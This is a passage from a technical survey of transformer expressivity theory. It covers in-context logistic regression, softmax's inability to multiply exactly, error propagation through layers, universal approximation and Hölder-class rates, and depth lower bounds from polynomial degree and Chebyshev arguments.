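For μ = 0.1 and an error of 10⁻⁴ per step, the theorem's formula gives k = 12 if its logarithms have base 2, so one step takes 35 layers. Strictly speaking, the total depth grows like the square of log log(1/ε), because k also contains a term of order log log(1/ε). The paper's summary gives the growth as log log(1/ε), but the difference hardly matters at any realistic accuracy.

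The attention in this construction is linear, so it forms H and g exactly from its inputs. The approximations come from the feed-forward steps. H needs each x_i multiplied by its own weight p_i(1 − p_i), and both factors are in the same token, whereas attention multiplies entries of different tokens and adds up the results. The construction therefore uses ReLU units for this product, as well as for computing p_i and the step length. An approximation with error e takes a few times 1/e units for a function of one variable and on the order of 1/e² units for a product. The product of p_i and the label is an exception. Since y is always 1 or −1, four units give it exactly:

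py = ReLU(p/2 + 2y) − ReLU(−p/2 + 2y) + ReLU(−p/2 − 2y) − ReLU(p/2 − 2y)

The number of units grows quickly because the analysis loses accuracy in two places. The step length contains a square root, which can turn an error of e near zero into an error of √e. In the convergence proof, the final error in w then scales as the square root of the error in each step. A final error of ε therefore requires products accurate to ε⁴, which take on the order of 1/ε⁸ units. For ε = 0.01, the number of steps is small, but the feed-forward layer needs on the order of 10¹⁶ units, ignoring constants that depend on μ.

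### Logistic regression with no approximation

A softmax layer can take an exact step for a related problem. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* replaces the logistic loss with the exponential loss, the average of exp(−y_i wᵀx_i), and drops the penalty on w. Write z_i = y_i x_i. The negative gradient of this loss, divided by the loss itself, is

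Σ exp(−wᵀz_i) z_i / Σ exp(−wᵀz_i)

This is an average of the z_i, weighted by the softmax of the scores −wᵀz_i. The first n tokens hold the z_i, and the last token holds w. One head, with the query from w and values αz_i, adds α times the average to w. This is a step of normalized gradient descent with step size α, where the gradient is divided by the loss rather than, as is more common, by its length. The layer needs no feed-forward step, and its width is twice the number of input coordinates. According to the paper, an earlier construction with ReLU attention only approximates gradient descent for logistic regression, and needs on the order of 1/ε² heads per layer for error ε.

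Suppose z₁ is (2, 0), z₂ is (0, 1), α is 1 and w starts at zero. Both scores are 0, and the first layer moves w to (1, 0.5). The scores become −2 and −0.5, so the second layer puts 0.82 of the weight on z₂, the example that w classifies less clearly, and moves w to (1.36, 1.32). The third layer moves w to (1.76, 2.12). w keeps growing, but its direction approaches (1, 2), which classifies both examples equally clearly. This is the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest wᵀz_i as large as possible for a w of length 1.

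The error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as order log n/(αL). In the example, the angle between w and the right direction is 0.069 radians after 10 layers and 0.0069 after 100. Each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many layers, whereas Newton's method would roughly double the number of correct digits with each step of its second phase. The two constructions solve slightly different problems, since the first finds a direction and the Newton construction finds a specific vector. The Newton construction needs fewer layers, but they are extremely wide and only approximate, while the first construction's layers are narrow and exact.

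### Why softmax cannot square a number

Gradient descent for linear regression multiplies residuals by inputs, which a single softmax head can't do exactly for all inputs. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, prove that such a head can't square every number exactly, and squaring is a special case of multiplication. Their intuition is that softmax can't implement polynomials.

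We can see this by letting the input grow. A softmax head outputs a weighted average of the values, so its output can't be larger than the largest value, and the values are linear in the input. If the input x becomes a thousand times larger, the output can grow only about a thousandfold, whereas x² grows a millionfold.

The head also can't compute x² exactly on a short range, say from 0 to 1. Its output is an analytic function of x, so its values on any interval determine it everywhere. If it equalled x² between 0 and 1, it would equal x² for every x, which the growth argument rules out. The same holds for any fixed number of heads and layers, because a composition of such functions is still analytic and still grows at most linearly. Adding ReLUs doesn't change this, because on a short enough interval each ReLU is either on or off throughout and acts as a linear map.

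This rules out exact squaring, not accurate squaring, so the question becomes how small the error can be. (In a multiplication test by Liu and colleagues, trained softmax transformers with eight layers had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.001.)

### Multiplying with small scores

The usual remedy is to make the scores so small that the exponential is nearly linear, since e^z is close to 1 + z when z is close to zero. To multiply a by b, let one token have the score δa and the value b, and let nine other tokens have score 0 and value 0. The head returns

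b · e^(δa) / (e^(δa) + 9)

which is close to 0.1b + 0.09δab when δ is small. Subtracting 0.1b and dividing by 0.09δ then gives approximately ab. Both operations are linear, so the network can do them with suitable weights. For a = 2, b = 3 and δ = 0.01 the result is 6.048, and for δ = 0.001 it is 6.0048. The error is proportional to δ.

In exact arithmetic δ could be arbitrarily small, but a computer rounds the head's output before the network divides it by δ. The division turns a relative rounding error of u into an error of about u/δ. A smaller δ therefore reduces the approximation error but magnifies the rounding error, and the two are equal when δ is √u. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the best achievable error is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. In 16-bit arithmetic with u = 2⁻¹⁰ it is about 3 percent.

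These figures illustrate the trade-off, but other softmax transformers can be more accurate. For example, adding a second head with the score −δa cancels the largest part of the approximation error, leaving an error proportional to δ² instead of δ. Balancing δ² against u/δ gives an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. With either construction, every multiplication loses a good part of the digits that the hardware provides.

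### How errors pass through later layers

Suppose that each layer adds an error of size e, and that each later layer multiplies existing errors by at most c. After L layers the total is at most

e · (1 + c + c² + … + c^(L−1))

If c is below one, the total error never exceeds e/(1 − c), however deep the network is. If c is one, the total is Le, and if c is above one, it grows exponentially with depth. The value of c depends on the numerical method and on what the tokens store. The totals below are for ten layers with an error of 0.0003 in each.

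| What a later layer does to an earlier error | Where this happens | Total after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares it, up to a constant | Newton–Schulz iteration | about 0.0003 |
| Halves it | Gradient descent that stores w, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 0.0006 |
| Leaves it unchanged | The query's entry in gradient descent that stores residuals | 0.003 |
| Triples it | Repeated cubing for the matrix exponential | 8.9 |

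The errors in the last row are relative to the quantity itself, so a total of 8.9 means no correct digit is left. Repeated cubing is therefore a poor choice for layers that multiply only approximately.

The two rows for gradient descent show that the same method can handle errors in different ways. If the network stores w and keeps the original labels, each layer recomputes the residuals, so later layers reduce an error in w as they would any other distance from the solution. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues instead overwrites the labels with the residuals, so the prompt no longer contains the information needed to correct an error. An error of 0.1 in the query's entry stays in the prediction however many layers follow. The same error in the first example's entry acts like a wrong label and, with enough layers, shifts the prediction by 0.06.

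The softmax constructions are self-correcting. Each layer of the transport network computes M from the stored points and the current u and v, so later layers correct errors in u and v. The only errors they don't correct are those that add a constant to every u_i and subtract it from every v_j, which are harmless because they leave M unchanged. In normalized gradient descent, w keeps growing but old errors don't, so they affect the direction of w less and less.

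For Newton's method, Giannou and colleagues work out how the errors combine. Once ν is below 1/6, it satisfies

next ν ≤ 3ν² + Cε

where ε is the error in each step and C is a constant. Take Cε = 0.0001. Starting from 1/6, the bound on ν goes through 0.083, 0.021, 0.0014 and 0.00011 and settles at 0.0001. The squaring removes the old errors, and what remains is essentially the error of the last step. The published proof concludes only that ν falls to the order of √ε, which would be about 0.006 here, and this is the second of the square roots behind the width of 1/ε⁸. The inequality itself supports a final error of order ε. With that, the same construction needs a width of order 1/ε⁴, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁸ units, times a constant, instead of 10¹⁶.

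## Reducing error with width or larger weights instead of layers

The constructions so far each approximate one known function or a small family, such as the inverse of a matrix, and most become more accurate by running more steps of an iterative method. Other theorems cover every continuous function on a bounded domain, or every function with a given degree of smoothness. Most of these functions come with no method for a network to imitate, so the networks in these proofs work like lookup tables. The table can be stored using layers, width, attention heads or digits in the weights.

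### Universal approximation

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, prove that softmax transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Each layer has only two heads of size 1 and four hidden units, so their construction reduces the error by adding layers. They measure the average error over all inputs rather than the largest error.

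Suppose the input has n tokens with m coordinates each, all between 0 and 1. That makes d = mn numbers in total. The proof divides the domain into cubes of side δ, so small that the function hardly changes within a cube, and the network works in three stages:

- Feed-forward layers round every coordinate to the grid.
- Attention layers give each token a number, its context id, that depends on the whole sequence and differs from one sequence to another.
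- Further feed-forward layers look up the output that belongs to each id.

The ids are necessary because a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The word "I" has the same vector in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", so without an id the lookup could not give it a different output in each sentence.

For example, attention can produce ids for two one-coordinate tokens on a grid with spacing 0.25. One layer adds four times the difference between the two entries to the smaller entry. A later layer does the same for the other entry, which is now the smaller one. The pair (0, 0.25) becomes (1, 0.25) and then (1, 3.25). For the six pairs of different grid values, the largest entry ends up as 3.25, 3.5, 3.75, 6.5, 6.75 or 9.75, so it identifies the pair. A final layer adds a large multiple of this largest entry to every token.

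For three tokens with two coordinates each and δ = 0.1, rounding takes 22 layers and the ids take 101. The lookup takes on the order of 500,000 layers if reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs, and about 3 million if the order matters. In general, the lookup needs on the order of n(1/δ)ᵈ layers. Yun and colleagues argue that nothing smaller can work in the worst case, because a continuous function can have unrelated values in different cubes and the network must memorize them all. Their argument depends on the assumption that each value needs its own stored number.

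### One attention layer is enough

Most of these layers use only their feed-forward step. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) shows that a single attention layer with one softmax head can produce all the ids if it has feed-forward networks before and after it.

Yun and colleagues use softmax with very large weights to imitate hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that one layer of hardmax attention can't produce the ids. For example, if two sequences have scores (18, 12, 0) and (18, 6, 0), and the scores also serve as values, hardmax returns 18 for both. Softmax returns 17.985 for the first and 17.99993 for the second because it gives every token some weight, so the sequences remain distinguishable.

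But the differences can be extremely small. For three tokens with scores up to 18, the lemma behind the proof guarantees a gap of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small for 64-bit arithmetic to represent near 18. The theorem for general tokens has the fourth power of the vocabulary size in the exponent, and with ten different tokens the guaranteed gap is below e^(−50,000) times the tokens' size. The later feed-forward network must turn such gaps into different outputs.

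Kajitsuka and Sato also trained simplified transformers of this kind to label words in news text. The one-layer model reached 98.7 percent accuracy on its training data after 800 passes, but the models with three and six layers learned much faster. The researchers conjecture that additional layers mainly speed up training on such tasks.

Using a single head can also greatly increase the number of weights the feed-forward part needs. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) study one-layer transformers on targets that combine several extreme values of a sequence, such as its largest number plus its smallest. With one head per extreme value, the required number of weights grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent does not depend on sequence length. With fewer heads, the exponent increases with length. For two extreme values and one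 head of size 2, their lower bound is of order (1/ε)^4.75 at 100 tokens and (1/ε)^61 at 1,000. The bound assumes that no weight exceeds 1, and it does not apply to a head wide enough to hold the whole sequence.

If the total width is fixed, using more heads also makes each head smaller. In *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate that 32 heads of size 8 is the best way to divide a total width of 256 for adding up the previous four tokens, when each token has 8 coordinates. Their trained one-layer models also did best with this division.

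### Rates for smooth functions

Continuity alone sets no limit on how small the cubes must be. Hölder smoothness does. A function is Hölder with smoothness α, where α is between 0 and 1, if for some constant K

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖^α

for all x and y. With α = 1, this means that the slope is at most K. Smaller values of α allow rougher functions, such as √x near zero, which has α = 1/2.

Within a cube of side δ, such a function varies by about δ^α, so an error of ε requires δ to be about ε^(1/α). The number of cubes is then about ε^(−d/α). He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, turn this count into a theorem for transformers with softmax, ReLU and all residual connections. At fixed width, on the order of ε^(−d/α) layers are enough. Width can replace depth, as long as there are at least six layers and

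depth × width is of order ε^(−d/α)

For d = 10, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the product of width and number of layers is 10¹⁰, ignoring constants. A network with 100 layers would need a width of 10⁸, and one with 100,000 layers would need a width of 100,000. Doubling the dimension d, halving α or reducing ε to 0.01 would raise the product to 10²⁰. Here too, ε is an average error over the domain.

The product doesn't include the precision required. He and colleagues also produce the ids with one softmax layer, but the gap they guarantee between ids shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of cubes, to roughly e^(−10⁴¹) in the example.

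Their lower bound on depth uses the VC dimension. If a positive output counts as "yes" and any other output as "no", the VC dimension of an architecture is the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way by changing its weights. For straight lines in the plane, with one side labelled "yes", the VC dimension is three. Lines can produce every labelling of three points that form a triangle, but there is no set of four points for which they can produce every labelling.

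Hölder functions can have a small bump or dip, slightly higher or deeper than ε, at each of about ε^(−d/α) points, in any combination. A network that comes within ε of all these functions at those points must be able to produce every pattern of signs, so its VC dimension is at least of order ε^(−d/α). He and colleagues show that a fixed-width transformer with L layers has a VC dimension of order at most L⁴. It follows that L must be at least of order

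ε^(−d/(4α))

In the example, the lower bound is about 316 layers, while the construction uses 10¹⁰. They attribute the gap partly to a loose bound on the VC dimension, which for ordinary fixed-width ReLU networks grows only like L², up to logarithms. If the same were true of transformers, the lower bound would rise to ε^(−d/(2α)), or 100,000 layers. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that fixed-width ReLU networks achieve exactly this rate, so the upper bound for transformers is probably too high as well.

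### Storing the table in the weights

The VC bound holds however large the weights are, so a softmax and ReLU transformer of fixed size can't approximate all Hölder functions to arbitrary accuracy. Li, Shen and colleagues avoid this limit by changing the activation function in the feed-forward steps. Their function is a triangular wave for positive inputs, equal to 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers, and a shifted exponential for negative inputs. Increasing a weight then makes the output oscillate more often without adding units.

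With this activation, they prove that one softmax head between two feed-forward blocks of fixed size can reach any accuracy. The blocks have three and four hidden layers, whose widths depend only on the number of coordinates per token. As the error ε shrinks, the largest weight grows. Its logarithm is at most of order ε^(−d/α), so its number of digits grows no faster than the number of cubes.

A weight can store a table of values. Li, Shen and colleagues give cell i of a table with k cells the code u = 2^(−i/(k+1)), so the codes for a two-cell table are 0.794 and 0.630. The network multiplies each code by 2m, where m is an integer, applies the wave and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. With m = 3, the outputs are 0.52 and −0.56, so this one integer stores the table (0.5, −0.5) to within 0.06. Changing m to 4 gives −0.30 and 0.92, which is a different table.

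Better accuracy requires a larger m. A random integer brings any one output within 0.01 of its target about once in a hundred tries, and both outputs about once in ten thousand. For k cells and accuracy e, we should therefore expect m to be of order (1/e)ᵏ, which has about k · log₁₀(1/e) digits. A more elaborate version needs fewer digits because a Hölder function changes little between neighbouring cells. After rounding, adjacent values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps, so each cell needs only one of three symbols, which removes the factor log(1/e) from the number of digits.

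Every architecture needs this much storage, whatever its activation. If each cube can independently have a bump or not, there are 2 to the power ε^(−d/α) possible functions, up to constants in the exponent. If the bumps are higher than 2ε, no network can be within ε of two of these functions. A network whose weights contain B bits can represent at most 2ᴮ functions, so B must be at least of order ε^(−d/α), or about 10¹⁰ bits in the example. The count of Yun and colleagues is right if each weight stores one value of the function, but a single weight with enough digits can store all the values.

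For feed-forward networks of fixed depth, Li, Shen and colleagues give the exact exchange rate. If W is the number of hidden units per layer and T the largest weight, the best possible error is of order

(W² log(eWT))^(−α/d)

Here W² is roughly the number of weights, and the logarithm is roughly the number of digits in each. The table below gives the combinations for d = 10, α = 1 and ε = 0.1 with 23 hidden layers, again ignoring constants.

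| Hidden units per layer | Largest weight |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10³⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10^4,340 |
| 100 | 10^434,000 |
| 23 | 10^8,200,000 |

The largest number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 3 × 10³⁸, so the second row is out of range. Precision is a bigger problem than range, because a 32-bit number keeps only about seven significant digits, and changing m from 3 to 4 was enough to lose the stored table. Li, Shen and colleagues leave numerical stability and efficient training as open questions.

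The same bit count helps interpret other theorems that use surprisingly small networks. In *Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) use one attention layer and feed-forward layers with ReLU and the floor function, which rounds down to an integer. The network needs on the order of log(1/ε) layers of width ε^(−2/α) log(1/ε), and the exponent does not depend on d. For ε = 0.1 and α = 1, this gives a width of about 230 and roughly 100,000 weights. To hold 10¹⁰ bits, the network would need about 100,000 bits per weight.

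*Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks* (2026) obtains linear convergence in depth for general deep networks. Each additional hidden layer makes the grid finer by a factor b and multiplies the error bound by b^(−α). With b = 10 and α = 1, each layer adds a decimal digit of accuracy, as a fixed number of gradient steps does in regression. But when d = 10, each layer also multiplies the number of cubes by 10¹⁰.

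### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The exponent d counts all input coordinates, but real data may vary in far fewer directions. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension s within the larger space. They construct a transformer with on the order of log s layers for any target accuracy, and they bound its largest error, not just its average error.

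As the error ε shrinks, the number of heads per layer and the number of working tokens both grow like s · ε^(−s/α), where s is the dimension, while the number of layers stays fixed. Ignoring constants, a two-dimensional surface with α = 1 needs about 200 heads per layer for an error of 0.1 and 20,000 for 0.01. With s = 10, an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹¹ heads. A lower dimension therefore makes the table smaller, and the extra width accommodates the table without more layers.

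The depth here is constant on a curved surface only if we count just the attention layers. The feed-forward part of each layer has on the order of log(1/ε) layers of its own, so the number of sequential steps still grows slowly as ε shrinks. On a flat cube, the feed-forward part has constant depth too.

Havrilla and Liao also tested the dimension's role in language models. Their theory predicts that when α = 1, the squared error falls as n^(−2/(2+s)), where n is the amount of training data. For models with 125 million parameters on three text datasets, the observed exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15 and within 0.02 of the predictions. This supports the importance of dimension more than the construction, since the test varied the amount of data and not the depth. They also had to estimate the dimension s from the internal vectors of a trained model, because text has no coordinates of its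 own.

### Why linear algebra needs so few layers

A symmetric 20-by-20 matrix has 210 independent entries. If we treated its inverse as an arbitrary function with α = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 10²¹⁰ cubes, and more if the matrix were badly conditioned. For κ = 10, Newton–Schulz iteration reaches a far smaller error in seven steps with a width of about 80.

The two results don't conflict, because the large number comes from the size of the class. A theorem about all Hölder functions covers an enormous number of functions, each of which needs different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the function. The matrix inverse is a single function with a short description. Its network needs no table, since the rule X(2I − AX) applies to every matrix in the range, and its weights are mostly zeros, ones and twos.

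Smoothness theorems use only the fact that nearby matrices have nearby inverses. They don't account for the identity AX = I, which the network uses in the iteration to measure and correct its own error. The theorems are more informative about functions with no known structure, for which a lookup table may be the best available method.

### General features in place of a problem-specific method

In-context learning lies between these cases, because the prompt supplies information about the function. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object to explaining in-context learning by constructions that imitate optimization algorithms. Such a construction can be no better than the algorithm it imitates, and gradient descent and Newton's method have global guarantees mainly for convex problems such as linear regression. Li and colleagues want a single transformer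 that can learn any function from a broad, possibly nonlinear class.

Their class consists of functions whose Fourier transforms satisfy a joint bound, which limits how much the functions can oscillate. This idea goes back to Andrew Barron's 1993 work. They choose J fixed features for the whole class, each a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 along some direction of the input. Every function in the class is approximately a weighted sum of these features, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to a small total. The transformer computes the features and then estimates the coefficients from the n examples in the prompt.

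Ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the class and the noise, the mean squared error is at most of order

1/√n + J/L + (log C)/J

where C is the number of representative pairs of function and input needed to cover the class. The terms come from having finitely many examples, layers and features, respectively. If log C is 100 and each term is to be 0.01, the transformer needs 10,000 examples, 10,000 features and a million layers. Its width is about 20,000, since each token holds roughly two numbers per feature.

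Those million layers find the coefficients by solving a Lasso problem, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They use the proximal gradient method, an optimization algorithm in which each round takes a gradient step and then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The term J/L is the error from stopping this method after L layers.

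Li, Jiao and colleagues describe their approach as combining general approximation with the imitation of algorithms, which is more accurate than calling it an alternative to optimization. The general features turn a nonlinear learning problem into a convex one, much as a feed-forward step before the attention lets the gradient-descent construction fit nonlinear functions. These features make the theorem far broader than those for linear regression, but its bound improves more slowly with depth. Halving J/L requires doubling the number of layers, whereas in well-conditioned linear regression, adding a fixed number of layers halves the error.

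## How many layers are necessary

A construction shows that a given number of layers is enough. Proving that fewer layers cannot work is harder, because the proof must rule out every choice of weights. For linear attention, a proof can do this by counting the degree of a polynomial.

Each layer's output is a cubic polynomial in its input, so a layer at most triples the degree, and L layers compute polynomials of degree at most 3ᴸ. Greater width and more heads don't raise this limit, because adding polynomials doesn't raise their degree. If a task requires degree 100, four layers cannot do it with any weights, because their degree is at most 81.

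### Why inversion needs a high degree

Suppose a polynomial p(x) approximates 1/x for all x between α and β with a relative error of at most ε. Then

q(x) = 1 − x·p(x)

stays between −ε and ε on the whole range. At x = 0, however, q equals 1 whatever p is. So q must fall from 1 to ε between 0 and α, then stay small all the way to β, which is κ = β/α times as far from zero. A polynomial of low degree can't be that steep just outside a long interval on which it is nearly flat.

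The best q of degree D is R, the rescaled Chebyshev polynomial that gave the varying step sizes for gradient descent, with R(0) = 1. Between α and β, R alternates between h and −h at D + 1 points. If another polynomial q of degree D had q(0) = 1 and stayed strictly between −h and h on that interval, R − q would have the same sign as R at each of these points. It would therefore have D zeros between them, plus one at x = 0, where both polynomials equal 1. A nonzero polynomial of degree D can't have D + 1 zeros, so no such q exists.

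The height is

h = 2 / (ρᴰ + ρ⁻ᴰ), with ρ = (√κ + 1)/(√κ − 1)

For κ = 10,000, ρ is 101/99. Degree 65 gives h = 0.507 and degree 66 gives 0.499, so getting the error down to one half requires degree 66. For small ε and large κ, the required degree is about (√κ/2) · ln(2/ε).

### The proof by rescaling

A network with arbitrary weights need not compute a polynomial in the matrix H of a regression prompt, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Gatmiry and colleagues get around this by multiplying all example inputs and labels by a number γ and leaving the query unchanged. The same hidden vector w* still fits the examples, so the correct answer w*ᵀx_q doesn't change, but H is multiplied by γ². If H was the identity, it becomes sI with s = γ², and the prompt stays within the class for every s from α to β.

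First suppose that attention may update only the labels and the prediction, as in the gradient-descent constructions. The inputs don't change, so every score between two examples contains exactly one factor of s, and each layer raises the degree in s by at most one. After L layers the prediction is a polynomial in s of degree at most L. At s = 0 the examples vanish and the prediction is zero, so the relative error is a polynomial of degree at most L that equals 1 at s = 0, like q above. The network therefore needs on the order of √κ layers, and exactly 66 for κ = 10,000 and an error of one half.

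If attention may also transform the inputs, the degree can triple with every layer, and the bound drops to order log κ. In the example, if the tokens hold a matrix A and the network must output its inverse, p needs degree 65. Three layers reach only degree 27 and four reach 81, so at least four are necessary. If the tokens instead use the regression format, the prediction has degree at most (3ᴸ − 1)/2 in s, which is 40 after four layers and 121 after five, so at least five are necessary.

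The second count uses a symmetry that the published proof leaves out. Replacing γ with −γ flips the sign of every example token. Linear attention then flips the sign of its outputs for the examples but not for the query, so the prediction contains only even powers of γ. Without this symmetry, the bound is still of order log κ, but the degree argument rules out only one-layer models when κ is 10,000.

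The published theorem states an error of at least one half for up to √κ layers, or 100 in the example, but its proof supports only an error of one quarter for up to √κ/6 layers, or 16. On the rescaled prompts that the proof uses, 66 layers with Chebyshev steps are enough to bring the error just below one half.

### Which activations the bounds cover

Gatmiry and colleagues state both bounds for linear attention and for attention that applies ReLU to the scores. The ReLU version is sound when the inputs never change, because rescaling multiplies each score by a positive number c, and ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

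When layers transform the inputs, later scores are polynomials in γ that can change sign. For instance, a score of γ² − γ⁴ is positive for γ below 1 and negative above it. Applying ReLU to this score gives a function with a kink, which isn't a polynomial. The proof includes the claim that the degree still at most triples, but it doesn't account for the kinks. Repairing it would require counting the polynomial pieces, whose number can grow with the number of tokens. The log κ bound therefore seems secure only for linear attention. Neither bound covers networks with ReLU feed-forward steps or softmax attention, where a factor in the scores can't be pulled out of the exponential.

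Each rescaled prompt is easy by itself, because its matrix is a multiple of the identity and has a condition number of 1. They are difficult together because one set of weights must handle every scale. Normalizing the examples first would remove this difficulty. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) uses a family of matrices whose eigenvalues all equal 1 except the smallest, which varies between 1/κ and 1. Normalizing by the largest eigenvalue leaves these matrices unchanged, so it doesn't make the problem easier.

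### Matching upper bounds, in κ and in ε

Both lower bounds have constructions that match their dependence on κ. Gradient descent with Chebyshev steps matches √κ, and Newton–Schulz iteration matches log κ. The looped network that Giannou and colleagues use inside Newton's method also has the right order, with 2 log κ inversion steps instead of log κ.

The theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues concerns a constant error and therefore gives no dependence on ε. Young's theorem does include it. The task there is Gaussian process regression, which predicts values at new points by applying the inverse of a matrix of similarities between the observed points. Young proves that an error of ε takes at least

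(√κ/4) · log(c/ε)

layers, for some constant c. This matches the Chebyshev construction in both κ and ε.

Young states the bound too broadly, for any transformer whose attention scores depend on the current contents of the tokens. In the proof, the network's response to small labels is a polynomial of degree at most 2L in a single attention matrix. But if a layer rewrites the inputs, the next layer has a different attention matrix, which could contain the square of the first. Newton–Schulz iteration works this way, which is why it needs only order log κ layers. The bound should therefore be limited to networks whose attention matrix stays the same from layer to layer.

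For layers that leave the inputs unchanged, the zero-counting argument settles the matter more sharply, because it works for every ε. No weights of this kind can have a smaller worst-case error than the Chebyshev steps, even with ReLU attention. When layers may transform the inputs, the same argument gives a lower bound of about

½ log₃ κ + log₃ ln(2/ε)

This has the same order, in both κ and ε, as the log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε) steps of Newton–Schulz iteration, but the constants differ by a factor of about three for large κ. The table compares the two for inverting a symmetric matrix with κ = 10,000, with one layer per step.

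| Largest relative error | Inputs unchanged | Lower bound, any linear attention | Newton–Schulz | Newton–Schulz with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 66 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 726 | 6 | 18 | 10 |

The method in the last column closes much of the gap with a small change to the weights. It starts from X = 2I/(α + β), whose largest possible residual is 1/c, where c = (κ + 1)/(κ − 1). After each step, it multiplies the new estimate by 2c²/(2c² − 1), then replaces c with 2c² − 1. This makes the residual a Chebyshev polynomial whose degree doubles with each step. The extra factor is close to 2 in early steps, so estimates that are far too small roughly quadruple instead of doubling. A looped transformer with fixed weights can't use this factor because it changes from layer to layer.

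The degree argument is simpler still when the network must reproduce an algorithm exactly. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, consider temporal-difference learning, which estimates the future reward to expect from each state of a system. After L steps, its estimate is

r + Ar + A²r + … + Aᴸ⁻¹r

where r holds the immediate rewards and A is a discounted matrix of transition probabilities. This has degree L − 1 in A, so a linear-attention network needs at least log₃(L − 1) layers to compute it. For 1,024 steps of learning, that means at least seven. If the tokens hold A, the doubling behind the fast pseudoinverse produces the sum in ten layers, since each layer doubles the number of terms. The network that Zhao and colleagues construct instead spends one layer on each step once it has encoded the data, but it also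 provides every intermediate estimate.

### The heat kernel doesn't need log(1/ε) layers

The repeated-cubing construction of Cheng and colleagues uses order log(1/ε) layers. To see whether this is necessary, we need the lowest degree at which a polynomial can approximate e⁻ˣ. Aggarwal and Alman (2022), in *Optimal-Degree Polynomial Approximations for Exponentials and Gaussian Kernel Density Estimation*, determine it up to a constant factor. For x between 0 and B, where B is at least 1, it is of the order of the larger of

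√(B · log(1/ε)) and log(1/ε) / log(log(1/ε)/B)

For a fixed B and a small ε, the second expression is larger and grows slightly more slowly than log(1/ε). Tripling at each layer reaches a degree of that size in about log log(1/ε) layers, so the degree argument cannot show that more layers are necessary.

When B = 3, an error of 10⁻⁶ requires degree 8, which two layers could reach, while repeated cubing needs 12 layers. An error of 10⁻¹² requires degree 13, which three layers could reach, while repeated cubing needs 24 layers.

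The lower bound is attainable here. The tokens hold the identity and the matrix A, scaled so that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 3. One linear-attention layer with two heads can compute A² and A³ and store them alongside A. Each head in the next layer multiplies up to three of the stored matrices, and the layer adds the results with any coefficients, so it can compute every polynomial in A of degree up to 9. The best of these approximates the exponential with an error of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. This construction needs more width because the tokens hold several matrices instead of one, and the number of stored powers grows roughly like log(1/ε). Repeated cubing needs less width but uses more layers than the problem requires.

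The dependence on the size of the matrix is closer to optimal. For large B, the necessary degree grows like √B, so at least about ½ log₃ B layers are necessary, and repeated cubing uses about log₃ B. Cheng and colleagues describe the linear dependence on B in their slower power-series construction as fundamental, which is true of the power series but not of other polynomials. With B = 1,000 and an error of 10⁻⁶, the terms of the series start to shrink only after the thousandth, whereas the best polynomial has a degree of roughly 120.

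### When one layer is enough

These lower bounds apply to networks that must handle a range of matrices. If every prompt has the same input covariance, the weights can contain its inverse. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, prove that a single linear-attention layer then reaches zero error as the number of examples per input coordinate grows, so more layers don't help in that limit. With limited examples, depth still helps because the sample covariance varies from prompt to prompt even when the true covariance doesn't.

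The one-layer solution works only for the covariance it was built for. Suppose the inputs in a new prompt have three times the expected variance in some direction. Each layer of a network of this kind multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 3 = −2, so adding layers makes the error larger. When Bordelon and colleagues rotate the covariance at random from prompt to prompt, depth helps even with unlimited examples.

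Depth can also help for a reason unrelated to conditioning. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, fix the total amount of numbers that tokens may exchange and ask whether spreading the exchange over several layers helps. For a hidden vector from a Gaussian distribution, one layer does as well as many, because the results of early measurements don't affect which measurements to make next. They then construct a hidden vector with one coordinate per branching point of a binary tree, where only the coordinates along one path matter. In a tree with ten levels, that is ten of 1,023 coordinates. Ten layers can follow the path by measuring one coordinate each, but a single layer must choose all ten measurements before any result is available.

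### Predicting a dynamical system

In some tasks the covariance depends on the very thing that the network has to learn. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, study sequences in which each vector follows from the previous one:

x_t = W x_{t−1} + noise

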